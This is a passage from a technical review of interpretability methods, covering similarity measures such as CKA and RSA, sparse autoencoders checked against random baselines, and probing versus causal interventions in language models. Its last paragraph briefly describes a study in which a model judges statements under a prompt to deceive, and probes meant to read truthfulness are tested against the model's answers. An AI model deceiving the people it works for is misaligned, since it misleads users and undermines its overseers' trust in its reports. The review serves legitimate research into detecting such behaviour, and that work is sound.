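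Cui and colleagues also tested which of 50 pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on the method used to randomise the weights, while corrected CKA identified all of them. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. The correction also removes any learned similarity that happens to follow the similarity of the raw inputs.

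When Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, the calibrated CKA stayed at zero, which looks like the opposite result. But their inputs were independent random vectors, which are all about equally far apart in high dimensions, so there was probably little similarity among the inputs for the networks to preserve. There is much more similarity among photographs or speech recordings, so a claim about learning still needs a comparison with untrained networks on the same data.

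### Testing the measures against behaviour

Similarity measures disagree often enough that researchers need an outside standard for choosing between them. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed an early one, that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes. The paper compared CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a form of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations.

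The first test compared BERT models trained from different seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model, so changing the seed affected the distance more than large differences in depth did. CKA did better on this test.

CKA did badly on the next test. The researchers deleted a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those along which they vary least. They stopped when the layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds, then checked how well a probe could still classify the sentiment of sentences. The probe's accuracy on the intact layer was 80%, and chance was 50%.

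| Measure | Components deleted before it registered a change | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA is insensitive to small components because it depends on squared variances. Suppose one component has a variance of 10 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, so the small ones make up half of the total variance. The large component's squared variance is 100, while those of the small components add up to 1. If all hundred small components are deleted, the CKA between the original representation and the reduced one is still √(100/101), or 0.995.

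For each measure, Ding and colleagues then tested how strongly a representation's distance from the best-performing one correlated with the difference in performance between the two. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models.

| What varied | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
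| Fine-tuning seed | accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent measure, but none did well in the last two rows. The third row also undermines the first test, because networks that differed only in their fine-tuning seed behaved differently on unfamiliar sentences. PWCCA tracked those differences best, so some of its sensitivity to seeds was justified.

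The first two rows use a probe as the standard, so any flaw in the probe affects their results too. They can show that a similarity measure and a probe agree, but not that either has found something the network uses. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports that no measure was consistently best across several later comparisons with behaviour. It also describes how moving a single input far enough in one of two identical representations can reduce the CKA between them almost to zero, while leaving the classes just as easy to separate.

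### Important properties with little variance

A network can rely on a property that barely affects its similarity scores. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which a small network had to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a string of bits. One answer was a simple linear function of the bits, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the linear answer explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear one about 5%.

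Analyses that treat variance as importance therefore miss the hard task. The first principal components clearly separated the inputs by the answer to the easy task, but barely by the answer to the hard one. RSA has the same bias. Under the formula for two independent properties, a property with a tenth of the variance gets a tenth of the RSA score, even if a probe decodes both without error.

The comparisons between networks were just as misleading. RSA scored a network trained on both tasks as very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not score as particularly similar even to each other. In another experiment, networks trained on several hard tasks scored as more similar to networks trained on easy tasks than to other networks trained on the same hard tasks. A researcher who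 relied on RSA would have wrongly concluded that the networks with the most similar representations were doing the most similar work.

The bias has at least two causes. One is that networks usually learn easy properties first, and properties learned early take up more variance. Training the hard task first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other is that a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways. To compute XOR, for example, it can draw its internal boundaries in different places, and no transformation can fully convert one solution into another because each discards different information. This spreads the variance over more directions and makes networks that solve the same task look less alike.

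Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. A toy version for addition hides each number by adding a secret number to it. With the secrets 58 and 21, the numbers 3 and 4 become 61 and 25. Anyone can add these to get 86, and someone who knows the secrets can subtract their sum, 79, to get the answer, 7. Full schemes can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications. Every step is systematic, but nobody without the key can easily read the intermediate values, so an ordinary probe or RSA would find nothing.

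The example proves that a system can use information without storing it in a readable form, but it is not evidence that neural networks do so. Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is too slow for most practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may lead networks to use simpler formats.

They still consider representation analysis useful. The easy property did affect the network's output, and the network trained on both tasks resembled the easy-task networks because it also performed the easy task. A positive result can therefore identify something real. But researchers who treat the strongest signals as a complete account may study what is easiest to detect and overlook the rest.

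Better measures are unlikely to solve this problem by themselves. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance. Ignoring variance altogether would give equal weight to noise, and in their network all but two directions in the final layer had no effect on the output. Interventions give stronger evidence, but researchers usually use the same biased analyses to choose what to change. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour, by listing everything the system can do and checking whether the representations found so far explain all of it. In the small network this would have exposed the omission immediately, because the strongest components could not explain its answers to the hard question.

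## Sparse autoencoders tested against random baselines

Probes and RSA can only test for properties researchers have already thought of. To find other properties, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. They hope that each direction stands for one concept. Two groups have tested this by replacing parts of the procedure with random numbers, and several of the standard scores fell less than expected.

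### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in language models often respond to unrelated inputs. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets its own direction, and only a few concepts are active on any one input. An SAE tries to recover those directions:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

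The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is the activity of one SAE unit. The decoder multiplies each unit's direction, a column of W_dec, by its activity and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, averaged over many activation vectors, as

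L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute activities, multiplied by a constant λ.

Suppose an SAE has three units with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and h is (3, 4). The activities (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild h exactly. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, which has a single active unit. TopK designs need no such penalty because they keep the k largest activities for each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit.

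Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, if it has any, so researchers score SAEs indirectly.

| Score | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | Divide the squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activations and subtract the result from 1. |
| Automatic explanation | A language model describes a unit from the texts that activate it most. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the unit. |
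| Sparse probing | Find the unit whose average activity differs most between two classes, and train a probe on that unit alone. |
| Editing | Give "Paris" some of the unit activities of "Tokyo". Check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French, and average the two results. |

### Random target models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. The first version used the weights from step 0 of training, the second used random weights with the same statistics as the trained ones, and the third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so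 two occurrences of "cat" got unrelated vectors.

They scored the explanations of 100 units from each SAE. In the main test, a language model received texts with certain tokens marked and used a unit's explanation to predict whether those tokens activated the unit. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. Among the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

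Explanation scores also depended weakly on the quality of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with twice as many units as the layer and four active at a time. These rebuilt the activations much less accurately than the standard SAEs, but their explanation scores were similar.

A unit that responds to a single token is easy to explain, and random layers preserve enough of the input for an SAE to find many such units. One unit in the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B responded to "trainers", whether the text was about shoes, tennis coaches or software. A unit in another random version responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". In the trained model, a unit in layer 8 responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies.

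To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each unit's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the unit's activity that falls on token v. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 bits for a unit that responds to one token and 3 bits for a unit that responds equally to eight. In the trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

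High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because units in the noise control had it too. They responded to many tokens, but with no pattern that an explanation could capture. In the random networks, high-entropy units tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained network had units with both high entropy and a good explanation. Entropy is still a crude measure of abstraction, as the researchers acknowledge. A unit that responds to "run", "Run" and "RUN" has higher entropy than one that responds only to "run", but it is hardly more abstract.

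Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random networks. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, which agrees with the larger gap in small Pythia models. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so a sparse code of the input already lines up with concepts. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare. Karvonen and colleagues could also check units against known facts about the board, a stricter test than asking a language model for an explanation.

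The 2025 version of the paper had a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title limits the claim to the metrics, and the researchers say that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

### Random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as it was and randomised the SAE. They trained three restricted versions of each design:

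- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 SAE units and 500 million tokens of training text. The paper's summary compares fully trained SAEs with random baselines and gives 0.90 against 0.87 for explanations, 0.72 against 0.69 for sparse probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing. The last two pairs come from the BatchTopK design with about 160 active units:

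| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 and 0.73 figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper's statement that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Its weaker conclusion, that a high score does not guarantee meaningful units, is better supported.

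Explanation and sparse probing scores depend only on when a unit is active, which the encoder determines. The baseline with a frozen random decoder still trains its encoder, so its probing score of 0.69 is weak evidence of how well random units perform. The baseline with a frozen random encoder is more relevant for these two scores. Only about 30% of its units had explanation scores above 0.7. It still reached 0.64 on probing, well above the chance level of 0.50, probably because a search through 73,728 random units will find some that happen to correlate with the concept.

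The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a great deal, because its units can move partway towards a concept's direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the concept's direction itself almost certainly lies outside the permitted distance of every starting direction. But if a unit starts at a random direction r, and a concept's direction f is at right angles to r, the unit can learn 0.8r + 0.6f. This has the required similarity of 0.8 with r and a similarity of 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with f. In that experiment, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

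The editing score can also be nearly as high for a failed SAE as for a trained one. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and its probes scored exactly at chance, but its editing score was 0.49, against 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. Half of the score measures whether other attributes stay intact, and they do when an edit does nothing. The test could hardly have shown an advantage for training in the Llama layer, or in the second Gemma layer, where every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

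### A test with known directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs also had 3,200 units, with the correct number active. A direction counted as recovered if some unit had a high cosine similarity with it.

When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which arranges units in nested groups) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 directions.

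In the second setting, the most common directions occurred in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of concepts in real text. Explained variance was about 71% for all four designs, so it did not show that TopK recovered far more of the directions (43%) than the others (7% to 9%). Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. The most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity here, and the most common 43% for almost 99%, so TopK mainly missed directions that hardly ever occur.

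TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where restricted TopK SAEs again scored close to fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. That is possible, but these metrics are too weak to show whether TopK also finds better directions in a real network.

### What each randomisation can show

As with probes, randomising the target model tests whether a score is evidence that the model learned something. If a random network scores as high, the score isn't evidence of learning, though the SAE may still have found learned concepts in the trained network. Randomising the SAE tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. If a frozen SAE scores as high, the score isn't evidence that training the SAE found the right directions. The language model may still have learned many concepts, and a frozen SAE can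 use them because it receives the trained model's activations.

Anyone claiming that a unit stands for a concept the network learned therefore needs both comparisons. Neither shows whether a second SAE trained on the same activations would contain that unit.

### Different seeds give different units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other to maximise the average similarity. A unit counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, two SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their units, and two larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

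Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of units unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's units still appeared in none of the others. Some of these units had good explanations, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains only one SAE could easily miss an interpretable unit that would have appeared with another seed.

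Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a better result in *Position*, with a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. They argue that the right design and training can achieve high consistency. Their figure is the average similarity of paired units, which is easier to raise than the share of pairs above a threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the units would count as shared.

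Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each unit reappeared in the other SAEs. About 52% of units reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing stable units damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable units more often responded to fragments of spelling, and the word "substring" occurred in 39% of their explanations, against 11% for stable units.

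As a group, the unstable units occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, although their individual directions differed, so they were not pure noise. Many different pairs of axes can describe the points in a plane, and SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different pairs. In that case the reproducible finding is the plane, and a label on a single axis means little.

Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, but explanation scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable units fell sharply, but many units still had high explanation scores. Testing stability requires SAEs trained from independent seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may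 partly reflect their shared starting point.

Other late-2026 studies confirm that the usual scores are poor measures of reliability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens had similar probing accuracy and only slightly worse reconstruction, but just 2% of its units closely matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether units stay active when a sentence is paraphrased. Raising the number of active units from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the chance that a rare unit stayed active from about 65% to 50%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction.

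### Comparison with simple probes

If SAE units correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should help with practical tasks such as probing, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using Gemma-2-9B. The study fitted logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE units that differed most between the two classes. It compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression.

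Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other methods improved test scores when the method for each task was chosen by its validation score. This avoided choosing SAEs by their test scores. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not help on average when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. Because validation scores are misleading when data is mislabelled, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in that case and found no advantage.

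SAE probes also generalised worse, on the whole, when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" and tested on sentences in another language. The eight units selected for it included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant unit improved the score, so the probe failed partly because it relied on coincidences in the training data. The explanations of the units helped diagnose this failure, although the researchers found that simple methods could provide many of the same insights.

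### Replies from defenders, and a return to neurons

Random baselines matter even more when SAEs are used for discovery than when they are used for probing, because a researcher who finds an unexpected concept has no labels to check it against. Defenders of SAEs can reply that probing is the wrong test, since someone with labelled examples already knows which concept to look for, while SAEs are meant to suggest concepts nobody has labelled. Peng and colleagues argue this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that their own results don't rule out other uses.

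Another defence of SAEs is that they may capture concepts in groups of units, which would fit the reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and edit units one at a time, and that even probes on five units did only 3% to 8% worse with the best random baseline than with the trained SAE. However, in five of the six comparisons in their tables, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline was larger with five units than with one, which gives this defence some support.

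Some researchers now doubt that a second network is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study most neurons directly.

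Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that selects a few groups of neurons for each token. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected groups raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages a neuron responds to from random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

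The sparsity finding may not extend to all models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction of a large model could therefore still involve many neurons.

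Reading neurons directly removes the variation between SAE seeds, because there is no SAE to train, but not the variation between training runs of the language model. Descriptions of neurons also need the controls that exposed the problems with SAE explanations, including comparisons with a randomly weighted network and with random directions in the same layer. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines.

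## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe direction, a neuron or an SAE unit can match a concept the network learned and still have no effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ for a sentence's topic and h₂ for its tense, and the later layers compute the answer from h₁ alone. A probe can read tense from h₂ perfectly, and may do far better than it would on any untrained network, but changing h₂ never changes the answer. Only an intervention, such as changing h₂, can show whether the network uses tense.

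### Properties the training task did not need

The practice of treating decodability and use as separate claims goes back largely to two studies from 2020. In the first, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built training sets in which a chosen property could not help with this decision. In one, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the three answers. In the others, either every subject or every object was singular.

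For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full dataset, in which the property varied. They then probed both versions on separate sentences. The table gives probe accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: varied | Pretrained word vectors: constant | New word vectors: varied | New word vectors: constant |
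|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. It fell sharply when the networks had to learn word vectors from scratch, so much of the information came from the pretrained vectors. The study did not include a network with entirely random weights, so it can't show how much of the remaining accuracy came from training. It does show that the networks did not need the property, but they may still have used it.

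In a second experiment, the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the answer, at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks with smaller layers. A network with spare capacity may therefore keep information only because nothing in training removes it.

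### Removing a property and measuring the damage

The second study, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing properties from BERT's activations. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and scale its weights to length 1, which gives a direction w.
2. As the network processes each input, subtract the part of the activations that lies along w: h′ = h − (h · w)w.
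3. Run the remaining layers on h′ and measure how much the output changes.
4. Repeat the test with random directions, because removing anything from a layer can do damage.

For example, if h is (5, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then h · w is 3 and h′ is (3.2, −2.4). h′ · w is zero for this and every other input, so the original probe can no longer tell inputs apart.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the first two steps, training a new probe on what was left each time, until no linear probe beat always guessing the majority class by more than one percentage point. This method is called iterative nullspace projection. They applied it to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, partly because its input included the word itself.

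| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
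| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can decode but the network's output does not depend on. Probes identified them with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information did not make the output worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. They also found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe decoded a property and how much removing the property harmed the output, although six properties are too few to settle whether the two are related.

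In the first row, removing grammatical links lowered accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop in the table, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 82. The difference is only 5 points, compared with 44 for the detailed parts of speech. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, accuracy was 4.7% whether they removed grammatical links or random directions, so that test provided no information about the links.

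Removing a property can also remove others that overlap with it. To check for this, the researchers gave BERT back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical links. The damage also varied by part of speech. With the word hidden, removing part of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

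### Why removing one direction is not enough

A network may still need a property even if removing the first probe's direction barely reduces its performance, because the layer can also encode the property in other directions. Many researchers remove only that one direction and treat a small drop as evidence that the network does not need the property. *Refit the Probe* demonstrates the problem in small networks trained on tasks such as parity (determining whether the number of 1s so far is odd). In one network, a new probe trained on the same layer after the first probe's direction was removed scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the removal.

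The paper explains this with a property y that a layer stores twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. In practice, a regularised probe would weight two identical copies equally, so removing its direction would delete both. But if the copies differ even just in noise, some of the property survives.

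Suppose each copy differs by 1 on average between the two classes, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the first copy and 0.2 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first copy four times the weight of the second. Removing that probe's direction changes the average difference between the classes from (1, 1) to (−0.18, 0.71), and a new probe still classifies 97% of inputs correctly.

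A large drop in task accuracy is no easier to interpret. On a task that involved tracking how deeply brackets were nested, removing one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still recover the depth perfectly. The network depended on that direction, but the test did not show how it would perform without the depth information.

On parity and a task about combining permutations, removing a single direction reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Iterative removal reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. However, most of these tests were on the last layer, and the property being removed was the answer itself. A network can hardly give the right answer after losing it just before the output, so the result is better evidence about the two removal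 methods than about how the networks work.

Iterative removal is also often incomplete. In larger pretrained models, it reduced the probe to chance performance in only 4 of 16 cases, and it does not target information that only a nonlinear probe could read. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that another property remained after one direction was removed, so it calls its ablation result uninterpretable rather than negative.

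### Two pathways to the same output

Even complete removal from one part of a network can have no effect if another part does the same job. Suppose A and B are both copies of an input X, and the output is Y = A or B:

| X | Y normally | Y with A set to 0 | Y with B set to 0 | Y with both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a network holds two copies of X and either is enough to produce Y, removing one copy leaves Y unchanged. A researcher who tests one component at a time would therefore conclude that the network uses neither copy. Removing both shows that Y depends on X. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one child had thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it.

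Mueller recommends adding a signal as well as removing it. When X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output Y from 0 to 1, which reveals the pathway through A without having to find B first. This shows that A can control Y, but not that it normally does.

Exact duplicates may be rare. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated this kind of redundancy in a large language model, where several causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect. Backup attention heads, which take over only when a researcher disables another head, are better documented. They make the disabled head seem less important than it is. Later layers can also restore a property removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

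### Flexible alignments can fit random networks

Other interventions swap information instead of removing it. Causal abstraction uses swaps to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might add the ones digits, record whether to carry a 1, and then add the tens. To test the carry step, a researcher takes two sums, such as 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11, which doesn't. A reversible function called an alignment map converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the carry. The researcher copies those coordinates from the second sum into the first, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. If those coordinates hold the carry, the answer changes from 91 to 81.

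Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer. Researchers usually train the alignment map to maximise this accuracy, so the map can learn the task itself, as a powerful probe can.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves how far this can go. If the map can be any reversible function, it can align any network with any algorithm under five assumptions:

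- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Some activation pattern at each layer can produce each output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Every input produces a distinct pattern, so a flexible enough map can in effect look up which inputs a swap combined and set the activations to give the required answer.

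The experiments also included networks that could not solve the task, which the theorem did not cover. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". On this task, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. They reached over 80% on a small random network that had to compare two pairs of vectors.

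Results were more believable when the map was limited to rotations. Accuracy on the sentence task then rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Nonlinear maps did badly when the test sentences used names missing from the map's training data, so testing on new names can expose some of these false alignments. A high score is informative only if the map is too limited to fit a random network equally well, and the researcher has to check this for each task.

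### Even simple maps can mislead

The problem remains even if the map is linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output. Suppose one activation in a layer stores the subject's gender, −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a second controls the verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". The network ignores gender when it chooses the verb. Both subjects are singular, so the activations are (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman".

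Now suppose the map treats the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) as a single feature. Copying that feature's value from "woman" into "man" changes the activations for "man" from (−2, −1) to (0, 1) and the verb from "is" to "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, although the connection comes only from the map.

Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found a more plausible false feature for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Swaps along it changed the answer as the algorithm predicted, but deleting the two dimensions the map used lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1%. The small drop is not conclusive, because the model may have a backup. The direction separating the sums was also at right angles to the one changing the answer, unlike in a genuine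 case involving grammatical agreement. The model may still represent the carry in some other way.

### Null models for interventions

The dead salmon argument for random baselines applies to interventions too, but comparison with a random network can't rule out every false result. A trained model that has learned to control verbs contains more structure that a map can use than a random network does, so a false feature could still pass the comparison. Researchers can check whether the map would fit almost any hypothesis by testing a deliberately absurd algorithm on the same trained model, such as one in which gender determines the verb's number.

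Removal tests should compare removing the probe's directions with removing the same number of random directions, ideally ones along which the activations vary as much. In *Refit the Probe*, one pretrained model's activations varied no more along the probe direction than along a random one, so seeing no effect from removing the probe direction was not evidence about whether the model used it. Researchers also need to train a new probe after the removal to find out whether the property is gone.

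*Decodability is Not Causality* tested whether a language model uses the features that matter to a probe, by removing SAE features while the model judged statements true or false under a prompt to deceive. Removing features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading more but the model's answers much less.

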